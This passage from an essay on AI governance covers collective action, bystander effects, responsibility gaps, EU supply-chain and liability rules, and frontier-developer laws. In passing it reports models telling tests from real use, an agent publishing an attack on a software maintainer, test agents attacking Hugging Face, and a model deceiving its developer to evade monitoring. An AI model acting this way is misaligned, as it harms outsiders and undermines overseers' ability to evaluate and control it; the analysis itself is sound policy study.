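In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range and found a sharp dividing line between narrow ranges, where groups often avoided disaster, and wide ones, where they almost always failed. With the payoffs above, an extra €1 chip is worth buying only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips. A range of 145 to 155 is narrow enough, but 140 to 160 is too wide. Halving the original range to 50 chips would be a considerable scientific achievement, but it would raise the chip's value to its buyer only from €0.20 to €0.35. Research may therefore have little effect on cooperation until it becomes quite precise.

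How far this carries over to AI is uncertain. Climate negotiators can at least measure emissions in tonnes, whereas AI safety has no common unit for restraint. The danger may also have no sharp threshold. The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe might never reach a point where one more step brings disaster. Any threshold that does exist may move, because a model that is safe today can become dangerous when someone connects it to new tools.

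The players in the experiments also had equal resources and lost equal amounts. Developers differ in both, and most victims of an AI disaster would be outsiders. The experiments are good evidence that uncertainty about a threshold can undermine cooperation among people who would otherwise cooperate. They are weaker evidence that developers would cooperate if they knew the threshold. A government could set a legal threshold in place of the unknown natural one, but crossing it would not automatically cause a loss, so someone would still have to inspect developers.

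### Evaluators who need the developer's permission

Outside evaluators could help locate the danger, but they usually need the developer's consent to test a model before release. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI gave METR sensitive information, including access to the model's reasoning and answers to questions about its training. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. METR disclosed this condition and said it had not applied to its other published reports. Readers have no independent way to check whether OpenAI changed any findings, though the condition does not show that it did.

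METR says it accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Refusing payment removes one source of pressure that commercial evaluators face, but METR still needs to stay on good terms with a company whose next model it wants to test.

In the inspection game, suppose the inspector is an evaluator, and reporting a breach makes it less likely to get access to the next model, a loss it values at 4. Catching a breach is then worth 4 to it instead of 8. If inspecting still lowers its payoff by 2, equilibrium evasion rises from 25% to 50%, even if the evaluator reports every breach it finds. An honest evaluator can cause this just by looking less often or choosing tests that are less likely to cause trouble.

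Evaluators also need more from developers than they used to. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so an evaluator who sees only a model's answers may be misled. Access to records of its reasoning or training could help, but developers have the most reason to protect this information. Alalawi and colleagues add that evaluators must compete with developers for computing power and skilled staff. Evaluators embedded in a company, as some developers promised in 2026, would see more but might need the company's permission to discuss it.

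### Regulators who watch each other

A government that wants stricter rules has to consider what other governments will do. Alalawi and colleagues leave this out of their model but suggest including it by letting developers move to more lenient jurisdictions and regulators copy the rules of jurisdictions that seem to be doing better. A country that acted first might then lose its developers without making the world safer, even though it would benefit if every country had strict rules.

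How serious this fear is depends partly on what the rule covers. Suppose compliance costs a developer 15, moving abroad costs 5, and sales in the country bring in 100. If the rule applies only to models built in the country, the developer saves 10 by moving. If it applies to every model sold there, as the European Union's AI Act largely does, moving saves nothing, and the developer would lose 85 by leaving the market to avoid the rule. A country with a large market can therefore act first with less risk than its officials may fear. But a country where the developer earned only 10 would lose the product, because compliance would cost more than the sales brought in. A sales rule also might not cover a dangerous model that a foreign developer used only internally.

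Rules in a large market can also influence other governments. Bova and colleagues mention the argument that the European rules may shape regulation elsewhere. If one compliant model is cheaper for a developer to build than two versions, other countries get some of the protection without passing a law. This makes a government's decision to act first more effective, but it also lets other governments free ride on its rules.

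Governments may also hesitate because the first to regulate has to find out which rules work. It has to hire experts, develop tests and repeal its mistakes, while later governments can copy the result. A government waiting for this reason would be happy for another country to go first, and is not worried about losing its developers.

The 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which governments recognised that AI could pose enormous risks, does little to resolve either difficulty. Alalawi and colleagues take it as a sign that some form of international coordination is possible and wanted. It is better evidence that coordination is wanted than that it is possible, because governments could sign without committing to any particular inspections or costs. A government that feared losing its developers would need assurance that other countries were enforcing similar rules. A government waiting to copy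 another country's rules might need help paying for the first tests, and it would have a further reason to wait if it heard that a neighbour had started drafting a law.

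## Why shared responsibility weakens the motive to act

The five companies all want somebody to repair the shared tool, and governments waiting for a neighbour to legislate first may likewise all want the law. Each party can still lose its motive to act, for several reasons. Acting takes money or effort, which may prove unnecessary if somebody else does the work. People may also feel less obliged to act when others could, and may expect to escape blame because outsiders can't tell whose fault the harm was. These reasons call for different remedies. A subsidy would make the repair cheaper, for instance, but it would not make any company answerable for leaving the tool unrepaired.

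### The volunteer's dilemma

Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed a game in which each of n parties decides whether to act, and one volunteer is enough to provide something they all want. Every party gains b if at least one acts and nothing if none does. Each party that acts loses c, which is smaller than b. A party does best to act if all the others wait, and to wait if any of them acts, so unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, the best choice depends on what the others do.

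The game has n equilibria in which exactly one party acts, but parties that can't communicate have no way to choose among them. If the parties are all alike, we would naturally expect each to act with the same probability. In equilibrium, each must then be indifferent between acting and waiting.

Acting is worth b − c for certain. Waiting is worth b if at least one of the other n − 1 parties acts. Let w be the chance that a party waits. All the others wait with probability w^(n−1), so waiting is worth b × (1 − w^(n−1)). The two choices are equally good when

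w^(n−1) = c/b.

Each party therefore acts with probability

1 − (c/b)^(1/(n−1)),

and the chance that nobody acts is w^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

Suppose the repair costs 10,000 dollars and saves each company 50,000, so that c/b is 0.2.

| Companies | Chance that a given company acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 2% | 20% |

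However many companies there are, each faces a 20% chance that all the others will wait, but its own chance of waiting rises as companies are added. The risk that nobody repairs the tool therefore rises too, mostly with the first few additions. If only one company depended on the tool, that company would always repair it, while going from ten companies to a hundred adds only three percentage points to the risk.

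If the repair costs 20,000 dollars, as in the original example, the chance that none of the five companies acts is 32%. Each company then gains 30,000 dollars on average, the same as if it did the repair itself, so the chance to free ride brings it no average benefit. If the five agreed on one company to do the work, that company would gain 30,000 dollars and each of the others 50,000. The chosen company would do the repair without any threat of punishment, because leaving the tool unrepaired would cost it more. If the repair cost more than any single company would save, somebody would have to pay the chosen company or penalise it for refusing.

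*Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* argues that this game describes many social dilemmas better than the prisoner's dilemma does, and likewise finds that larger groups are less likely to produce a volunteer. But *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) studies tasks in which the burden of volunteering falls exponentially as more people join in, and finds that a larger group can be more likely to complete them if that burden is low enough. A repair that several companies could test together might be one such task.

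People also don't follow the equilibrium closely. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had participants play the game once, in groups ranging from three people to about a hundred. A higher cost made them less willing to volunteer only in the smallest groups, and their willingness did not change steadily with group size. The formula therefore helps explain the incentive more than it helps predict what a particular group will do. It also assumes a single decision, whereas a company that waits this month can still make the repair next month. Delay is therefore more likely than no repair at all, but it is still dangerous if an attacker finds the weakness first.

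### What bystanders do

In 1964, the *New York Times* reported that 38 people had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York and that none had called the police. Later research has questioned that account, but the report led two psychologists to ask whether nobody had helped because there were so many witnesses.

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put students alone in small rooms to discuss personal problems over an intercom. The other voices were all recordings, including one of a man who mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn, he began to stammer, choke and ask for help. Each student could not talk to the other listeners or find out what they were doing. Darley and Latané varied how many people the student believed were listening, and timed how long the student took to leave the room and report the seizure.

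| Bystanders, including the student | Students tested | Reported before the man's voice was cut off | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Darley and Latané suggested that bystanders share both the duty to help and the blame for not helping, and that each can suppose someone unseen is already acting. The students who stayed in their rooms seemed to them still undecided about helping, rather than indifferent. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the man was all right. Students who believed others were listening said this had not affected what they did. If they were sincere, people may not notice the effect in themselves, and a company would learn little by asking its staff whether they feel less responsible in a large team.

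The victim's chance of getting help also depends on the size of the group, because a larger group contains more potential helpers. If each of n bystanders helps with probability P, independently of the others, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − P)^n. With the figures in the table, this is 85% for one bystander, 86% for two and 84% for five. The victim would have been about equally likely to get help by the time his voice was cut off, but help from a large group would have come later. Darley and Latané calculated that after 45 seconds he had about a 50% chance of help with one bystander and no chance with five.

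The same figures are roughly what the volunteer's dilemma predicts. If 62% of people act when there are two bystanders, c/b must be 0.38, and the formula then predicts that 21% will act when there are five. That would be about three of the 13 students in that group, and four (31%) acted. The experiment therefore can't show whether students were weighing the burden of helping or felt less obliged to help.

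*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) reviews the many studies that followed, which show that a person is less likely to help when others are present. *Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues) cites that review for a small to medium effect, but measures how often a victim gets help from anybody. It uses surveillance recordings of 219 public conflicts, from arguments to serious violence, in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in to calm the conflict or help a victim in 90.9% of them. On average there were about 16 bystanders and just under four helpers, so most bystanders did not step in. Each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would help by about 10%.

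Philpot and colleagues counted a calming gesture as help and treated everyone except the two original opponents as a bystander, including any friends of theirs who were present. Both choices raise the measured rate of intervention. The larger crowds may also have gathered in places where people were more willing to intervene for other reasons. Even so, the recordings are good evidence against the popular belief that a victim in a crowd will usually get no help.

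### From bystanders to organisations

Any sense of duty in a company belongs to the people who work there. An engineer who sees a warning in a channel with fifty colleagues is in much the same position as the students, particularly if she can't tell whether anyone has started to investigate. Job descriptions can add to the problem. Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020), in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, describe engineers who consider themselves responsible for a product's quality and expect managers, liability officers or social responsibility staff to deal with its wider effects. The managers may think their duty is to produce revenue, and the ethicists the company consults may have no real say. Schiff and colleagues base this on a review of earlier work and don't measure how often this happens.

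The percentages from the bystander studies don't apply to companies. The students were strangers with a few minutes to act and no assigned roles, whereas companies have months to decide, lawyers to advise them and ways to contact one another. The students also gained nothing from the seizure, but a company may profit from a risky function, and self-interest alone may explain why it keeps the function. The 90.9% from the street recordings also doesn't mean that somebody will usually repair shared software, because people in a street can see the conflict and tell at once whether anyone is helping.

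The most likely lesson for organisations is that it matters whether they can see what others are doing. Like the students, companies that keep their safety work secret cannot observe one another, so each can suppose that a rival is already repairing the tool. Openness would correct that mistake, but a company that saw its rivals doing nothing might conclude that the weakness was not serious. Researchers could study this directly by comparing how long shared software stays unrepaired when few or many companies depend on it. They would have to account for popular software attracting more people who look for faults.

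It is less clear whether small companies leave work to more capable ones. In one version of the experiment, the other listener said he was a premedical student who occasionally worked in a hospital's emergency wards. All five students in this group still reported the seizure, but five people are too few to settle the question.

### The problem of many hands

A party also has less reason to take care if nobody could hold it responsible for the harm afterwards. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the difficulty of assigning responsibility the problem of many hands. As Ryan and colleagues summarise it, so many people and groups contribute to what a complex organisation does that it is hard, even in principle, to determine who is responsible for the result. Thompson later gave the banking crisis of 2007 and the Gulf oil spill of 2010 as examples, and noted that some people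 unfairly escape blame in such cases while others unfairly receive it.

Serious harm can follow even if every contributor does acceptable work. Suppose a scan passes through four stages before a doctor sees the result. The scanner's software smooths the image, a vendor compresses it, the AI model examines it, and the hospital's settings hide low-confidence alerts. Each stage loses 4% of the tumours that reach it, which is within the accepted limit of 5%. Together, the four stages miss about 15% of the tumours (1 − 0.96^4).

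A hospital might never knowingly accept a service that missed more than 10%. But none of the four contributors could have met that standard alone, because even if one stage had been perfect, the other three would still have lost 11.5%. Two perfect stages would have been enough. Nobody had set a limit for the service as a whole, and each contributor could truthfully say that setting one was not its job.

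In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described "many hands" as one of four barriers to accountability in a society that relies on computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, examines how machine learning has changed these barriers.

| Barrier | How people avoid answering for harm | How it applies to AI |
|---|---|---|
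| Many hands | So many people contributed that nobody can isolate the fault | Developers build on other companies' models, which are themselves the work of many hands |
| "Bugs" | People treat errors as an unavoidable part of software | Some errors really are unavoidable, because models work with probabilities |
| The computer as scapegoat | People blame the machine and overlook those who built or used it | Talk of intelligent, autonomous systems makes the machine look like someone who can be blamed |
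| Ownership without liability | Companies own and sell software but disclaim responsibility for it in their terms | An open-source licence can disclaim liability along a whole chain of developers and users |

The change to the second barrier is the most awkward. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector that its developers expect to be 94% accurate. If it reaches that accuracy, they can describe every missed cancer as an expected error. If it does much worse, they can call the shortfall a bug, even though the cause may be unsuitable training images. An expected error rate may excuse an individual mistake, but it doesn't show that the developers chose suitable data or that the hospital was right to use the product.

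One person can still be blamed for a harm that many people contributed to. Ryan and colleagues describe the "liability sink", a human operator who is blamed for a system's outputs without having created or fully understood them. In the example, this would be the doctor, who saw the patient last but had no control over any of the four stages. Blaming the doctor would give the other contributors little reason to improve their work.

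### Diffusion and gaps in collective decisions

Logicians have tried to define these problems precisely enough to prove which procedures avoid them. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, start from the principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt stated this principle in 1969 to argue against it. Naumov and Tao count a party as responsible for an outcome if, at some point in the process, it had a strategy that would have guaranteed a different outcome whatever the others did. A procedure allows diffusion of responsibility if at least two parties can be responsible for the same outcome.

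In their main example, the US Congress passes a bill, the president vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. The president could have made the bill law by signing it, and Congress, which they treat as a single party, could have done so by overriding the veto. Both are therefore responsible for the bill's failure, and each can blame the other.

Naumov and Tao prove that a procedure can avoid diffusion only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that it always reaches a point at which one party can bring about any of the possible outcomes by itself. If there are only two parties, one of them must have this power from the start. The theorem covers procedures in which parties act in turn and know what the others have already done. Concentrating power in this way does not guarantee that a procedure avoids diffusion. Under the American procedure, Congress can kill a bill or pass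 it over a veto, yet diffusion is still possible.

To illustrate the definition, suppose three directors vote openly, one after another, on whether to release an AI model, and the majority decides. In each row of the table, the result is two to one for release.

| First director | Second director | Third director | Who could have guaranteed a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | Delay | Nobody |
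| Release | Delay | Release | The third director |
| Delay | Release | Release | The second and third directors |

In the first row, neither director who voted for release could have guaranteed a delay by voting for one. Two colleagues could have outvoted the first, and the third could have sided against the second. In the last row, either of the two who voted for release could have stopped it by voting for delay. So nobody, one director or two directors can be responsible for the same result, depending only on the order of the votes.

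Naumov and Tao mention that a majority vote on paper ballots avoids diffusion without giving anyone such power. Their theorem doesn't apply to this kind of vote, because people vote without knowing the other votes. But a paper ballot among the three directors avoids diffusion only because no single director can guarantee the result, so by the same definition nobody is responsible for it.

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, call this second problem a responsibility gap and contrast it with diffusion. Responsibility is diffused if, for example, the fish in a river die only when two factories both pollute it. Either factory could have saved the fish, so both are responsible. A gap can arise in the many US states where a prisoner on death row is spared only if a clemency board and the governor both agree. If both refuse and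 the prisoner is innocent, neither is responsible by this definition, because neither could have prevented the execution alone.

The two remedies for the shared tool differ in the same way. All five companies are responsible for the missing repair because any of them could have made it, but nobody is responsible for the danger that remains, because no company could have ended it by giving up the risky function alone. Sign-off rules can create either problem. Requiring two signatures for a release makes both signatories responsible for a harmful one, since either could have stopped it. If an emergency shutdown needs two signatures, neither signatory can guarantee it, so a failure to shut down may leave nobody responsible.

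Having the parties act in turn can close some gaps. Jiang and Naumov describe a dance team of one woman and two men, whose rules require the woman and at least one man to wear the same colour. If all three choose without consulting, none can guarantee a match. If the woman chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible for a failure. If she chooses first, either man can match her, so both are responsible. But changing the order does not help in the clemency case, and it can never remove diffusion that exists when everybody acts at once. Jiang and Naumov also prove that, under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, no general method can efficiently check large procedures for gaps or diffusion.

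These results depend on a strict definition of responsibility. It seems wrong to say that two directors who voted for a dangerous release bear no responsibility because their colleagues might have outvoted them. Jiang and Naumov mention another account, under which the clemency board and the governor are both responsible because each took a step that ensured the execution. The proofs can help people design procedures in which somebody has the power to prevent harm, but they don't show that people without that power are blameless.

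### Whether accountability can be impossible

Nguyen and colleagues go further than the logicians, claiming that some combinations of people, institutions and AI systems make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort". They call this constitutive unaccountability. They argue that being accountable is a status, like being a company director, which institutions give to a party they expect to be able to answer for its own conduct. If no such party is available, nobody can be held accountable.

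Nguyen and colleagues base this on 20 conditions from their papers and interviews, 17 of which they found in OpenClaw. But they also place the conditions on a scale of how hard they are to fix, which weakens the claim considerably. A company can fix some with existing measures, such as allocating responsibility clearly among its staff. Most of the others would need new rules or incentives, which are possible but contested. Accountability is impossible in principle only where it would have to fall on something that lacks the necessary capacities, such as an AI system that can't experience punishment. Even then, they accept that a law could make people liable instead. One interviewee, a computer science professor, compared this to a dog bite, where "you are not going to sue the dog" but its owner.

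The "regardless of effort" claim is also partly true by definition. Nguyen and colleagues say that no effort can succeed while the combination stays the same, but an effort that did succeed, such as a new liability rule, would count as changing the combination. We therefore can't use the claim to predict whether a particular reform would work.

The count of 17 needs similar care because some of the conditions turn up almost anywhere. Three of the 20 questions ask whether the AI system is a legal person, whether it is like a natural person who can bear responsibility, and whether it can understand or learn from consequences. The answer to each would also be no for a spam filter. Other conditions can change quickly. After the OpenClaw agent published its attack on a software maintainer, for more than a week nobody could identify its operator. A registration requirement might have fixed this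 without changing the agent. Cooper and colleagues likewise regard tracing harm through reused models as a technical problem that people can address, not a limit on what anyone can know.

Nguyen and colleagues found that the conditions reinforce one another. They identified eight such links, each supported by at least three passages in the papers or interviews. For example, commercial secrecy makes a system harder to understand, which makes it harder to supervise as it changes. A reform that removed only one condition might therefore achieve little. Nguyen and colleagues also describe people who are formally responsible for a system but have no authority to intervene in it, a problem that giving someone a title would not solve.

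*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) considers groups of people and AI systems that influence one another, such as doctors working with a system that reallocates ventilators based on its own predictions. It offers a mathematical proof that once the AI systems act independently enough of their supervisors, no way of dividing responsibility among individuals can meet all four of these requirements: nobody is responsible without having contributed to the outcome, nobody is responsible beyond what they could foresee, at least one party bears a substantial share, and the shares together account for all of the responsibility.

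Suppose a doctor could foresee enough to bear at most 20% of the responsibility for a death, and the developer at most 30%. If nobody else contributed, at least half of the responsibility is left unassigned. Tibebu and Shemtaga confirmed their predictions on 3,000 simulated groups, but they built these groups on the theorem's assumptions, so the simulations don't test whether real hospitals meet them. They propose holding groups responsible together, as courts sometimes do when several defendants cause one indivisible harm.

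### Whether responsibility is a fixed sum

Several parties can arguably each be fully responsible for the same harm. In many cases responsibility isn't a fixed quantity to divide, so it makes no sense to say that some is left over. The second factory's pollution doesn't make the first only half responsible for the dead fish, since either factory could have saved them all. Likewise, a bystander's duty to help a choking man doesn't shrink to a fifth because four others can hear him. Adding parties may weaken each one's sense of duty and make fault harder to prove, but it doesn't reduce what any of them ought to do.

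The blame and penalties each party faces need not shrink as more parties become involved, and this affects the motive to act. Compensation is different, because a victim who has lost 50,000 dollars can't claim that sum five times, and the work may also need doing only once. Suppose again that five companies could each make a repair for 10,000 dollars, and each would lose 50,000 if nobody made it. A regulator would also impose a penalty of 50,000 if nobody acted. If the companies split the penalty equally, each has 60,000 at stake, and the volunteer's dilemma gives an 11% chance that nobody acts. If each must pay the full penalty, each has 100,000 at stake, and the chance falls to 6%.

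A separate debate concerns AI systems whose behaviour nobody can predict. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines which learn for themselves create a responsibility gap, because their makers can't foresee what they will do and so can't fairly be blamed for it. Daniel Tigard denied in 2021 that technology creates such a gap. He has also developed a forward-looking account of corrective responsibility, which focuses on putting things right. Others accept that gaps can exist but doubt that they matter much. One philosopher whom Ryan and colleagues cite sees advantages in them, because a gap can spare people unfair blame and relieve them of hard decisions. Ryan and colleagues don't accept this as a reason to leave gaps alone, because they argue that unclear duties are what expose people to unfair blame.

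Matthias's argument is strongest for harms that nobody had reason to expect. It is weaker when a developer releases a system it knows is unpredictable. Even if the developer can't foresee the particular harm, it can expect some unforeseen outputs and decide how much testing and supervision they call for. Tigard's forward-looking approach fits these cases better, because a duty to watch for harm and correct it doesn't depend on having predicted it. But if several companies could carry out that duty, each may leave it to the others, so somebody has to decide which of them will do it.

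## How law divides responsibility for AI, tested on the incidents of 2026

A legislature can decide in advance which company must guard against a harm, and a court can decide afterwards which company must pay for it. Both have to work out who could prevent such a harm. That is hard when a product passes through several companies before anyone uses it. It should be easier when one company does everything itself, as OpenAI did in July 2026, when agents it was testing attacked another company, Hugging Face.

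### One product, from base model to patient

Suppose a hospital's clerks use an AI agent every day to manage appointments. A developer trained the underlying model and sells access to it, and a vendor used the model to build the agent. The agent cancels a patient's follow-up scan, and doctors find her tumour a year late.

Three reasonable decisions together caused the cancellation. The vendor had told the agent to delete duplicate bookings, and the hospital had told it to treat two scans of the same organ within six months as duplicates. Neither instruction did any damage while the agent still asked a clerk before deleting anything. Then the developer updated the model to ask fewer questions, because customers found the questions annoying.

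Companies put standing instructions like these in a "system prompt", a text that the model receives before each request. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that every organisation in the chain can add a system prompt but can see only its own.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change | Who pays it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained and tested the model | The model, including the date of each update | The vendor, for each use |
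| Vendor | Its own instructions; complaints from customers | The agent's tools, instructions and permissions | The hospital, for a subscription |
| Hospital | Its own instructions; its patients' needs | Its settings, and whether a clerk must approve cancellations | Patients, insurers or taxpayers |
| Clerk | The calendar | Single bookings | The hospital |
| Patient | The missing appointment, if she notices it | Nothing | Nobody, though she bears the harm |

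The cheapest safeguard would be to have a clerk approve every cancellation. The hospital could order this at once, but it doesn't know that the developer's update has made this check necessary.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, call the limit of what each party knows about the supply chain its "accountability horizon". A company usually knows the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones they deal with, but little beyond that. To manage a risk properly, somebody would have to know both how the developer made the model and how the hospital uses it, and often nobody does. Cobbe and colleagues therefore doubt that laws based on risk management suit such chains. This goes a little too far, because some safeguards work without full knowledge. For example, a clerk can catch a wrong cancellation without knowing anything about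 how the model was trained.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why a business that uses AI may never hear of a risk. A supplier may withhold the information, usually for commercial reasons. The supplier may not know that it has created the risk. Or the risk may come from the way several companies' work fits together, as it did with the cancelled scan. Better disclosure would help with the first problem but would do less for the cancelled scan, because no company had a fault to disclose.

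Real supply chains are much larger than this one. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract relationships from public documents about 36 model providers. After filtering, the data contained 4,520 organisations and 37,472 ties. Counting only ties in which one organisation supplies another, the paper found 852 organisations up to two steps downstream of OpenAI. Some of these get OpenAI's models through a third company. ByteDance, for example, gets access through a licence from Microsoft.

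Cen and colleagues also found that the best-connected 10% of companies held about 80% of the ties between companies. If the real market is that concentrated, a legal duty on a few hundred companies would reach a large part of the industry, but the method exaggerates the concentration. The search started with 36 large providers, which makes those providers look central. It also counted a relationship once for every month in which a document mentioned it, so companies with more press coverage appear to have more ties. The data also leave out private contracts, which often determine who pays when something goes wrong.

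### Engineers who look up or down the chain

*Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) is based on interviews with 27 people who build AI systems in companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm but saw dealing with it as someone else's job, almost always someone outside their own team. One compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment and can't stop a customer from turning the pipe into a gun barrel.

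Another engineer, who had published a demonstration of machine translation, thought the client who eventually deployed such a system should deal with biased translations. He also declined full responsibility for the framework he had built on, because it belonged to an open-source project. A technical lead at a company that made virtual reality software for defence clients was relieved that programme managers dealt with the customers, and he wanted to stay out of those conversations.

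Widder and Nafus trace this attitude to modularity, the practice of building software from parts that people can use without knowing how they work inside. Modularity gives nobody a reason to look for harm that arises from how the parts interact, though it does have advantages, since an engineer who had to follow every use of a general tool would have little time for other work. Widder and Nafus suggest building on existing relationships along the chain instead of giving each engineer a longer checklist. Before accepting a new version of the model, the vendor in the hospital example could ask its customers which instructions they had added.

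The interviews can't show how common the attitude is, because the sample was small and Widder and Nafus found some participants through existing contacts. All but one were men. They could recognise harm quite easily once they stepped outside their role as engineers, which suggests that employers could change the attitude by changing the role.

### How the European Union assigns duties

The EU's AI Act gives different duties to different roles. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) distinguishes model providers, system providers and deployers. In the example, these are the developer, the vendor and the hospital. Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice explains how and names four risks they must always consider, including loss of control and cyberattacks.

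The vendor has the most demanding duties, but only if its system is "high-risk". A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product or because its intended use is on a list in the Act. That list includes sorting emergency patients by urgency but not booking appointments, so the scheduling agent is probably not high-risk.

Suppose the hospital then starts using the same agent to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first. By changing the agent's purpose, the hospital becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on duties for design and testing that it had no part in. Cobbe and colleagues criticised this rule when the Act was still a proposal. They warned that downstream companies would have to answer for work they couldn't inspect, while the company that did the work would have no duties. They also warned that downstream companies might be tempted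 to claim compliance they couldn't check.

A 2026 amendment addresses part of this criticism. It requires the original provider to give the new one technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failures, and let it test the system. But the original provider is exempt if it has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for a high-risk use. A careful vendor will put that restriction in every contract, which will leave the hospital in the position Cobbe and colleagues feared, with no right under the amendment to the information or testing.

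Draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 would limit a similar loophole. A general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider consistently excluded high-risk uses in all its materials. A vendor that advertised its agent to emergency departments could not avoid that classification by excluding the use in the small print.

Agents also fit these roles badly because the Act assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable once it is in use, but an agent's behaviour depends heavily on its surroundings. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. After early losses, an improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The developer's tests would not have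 been enough to show how the agent would behave for a different customer.

An agent can also bring in other AI systems while it works. If the hospital's agent used an outside translation agent that misstated a patient's symptoms, it would be hard to say who had deployed the translation agent, because the hospital benefited from it but nobody there chose it or knew it existed.

Reed and colleagues propose that the business using the AI should remain primarily responsible, while its suppliers share responsibility according to what they contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Microsoft funded their research, though the proposal would increase the duties of large suppliers like Microsoft. European data protection law already divides responsibility in a similar way. As Cobbe and colleagues explain, the EU's highest court has held that several companies can be responsible for one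 chain of data processing, each for the parts it influences, whatever their contracts say. But companies that share control must also agree on how to divide their duties, and they can't do that if they don't know of one another.

These questions are not yet urgent for high-risk systems, because the EU has postponed the duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay gives lawmakers time to adapt the rules to agents, but hospitals will be buying agents before the duties apply.

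### Who pays after the harm

Even if every company had clear duties, the patient would still need compensation. In an ordinary negligence case, she would have to prove that somebody was careless and that the carelessness delayed her diagnosis, although three organisations would hold most of the evidence. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

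The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, fills part of the gap. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. The patient would have to show that the product was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that anyone had been careless. Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the injury. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, so she could sue both the developer and the vendor. Her claim against the hospital, which supplied a service, would depend on national law.

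When several companies are liable for the same damage, the Directive makes them jointly and severally liable, so the victim can collect the full sum from any of them. The company that pays can then claim the others' shares back. Under several liability, each company would owe the victim only its own share.

Suppose a court awards the patient €900,000 and finds the developer 70% responsible and the vendor 30%.

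| | Vendor can pay | Vendor is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | Patient receives €900,000; developer pays €630,000 | Patient receives €630,000; developer pays €630,000 |
| Joint and several liability | Patient receives €900,000; developer pays €630,000 in the end | Patient receives €900,000; developer pays €900,000 |

The rule matters most when one company can't pay. The patient then bears the loss under several liability, and the developer bears it under joint and several liability. Joint and several liability therefore gives the developer a reason to check whether its customers are insured before it sells to them.

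The rule can also affect how careful the developer is. Suppose a test costs the developer €40,000 and reduces the chance of this harm from 10% to 4%. The test is worth doing because it reduces expected damages by €54,000. But a developer that expects to pay only its 70% share would save €37,800, so it skips the test. If the vendor is bankrupt, joint and several liability makes the developer liable for all the damages, so it would save the full €54,000 and does the test.

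If the vendor can pay, the test saves the developer €37,800 under either rule, and the two companies need a contract to share its cost. The vendor saves €16,200, so it could pay the developer €5,000 towards the test and both would gain. This assumes that they know of each other and of the risk, and that skipping the test doesn't increase the developer's share of the blame, which it might well do in court.

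Joint and several liability can be harsh on a company that contributed little to the harm but has money. Many American states have restricted it for that reason. California courts can generally make a defendant pay all of a victim's economic losses, such as medical bills, but only its own share of the compensation for pain and suffering.

### State laws for the largest developers

California and New York have passed laws that place duties directly on the largest developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.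 Neither law gives an injured person a new right to sue.

This approach avoids the problem of dividing responsibility along a chain, but it depends heavily on what counts as an incident. Under the Californian law, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, if the deception happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer might therefore not have to report agents that broke into another company's computers but injured nobody.

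### The attack on Hugging Face

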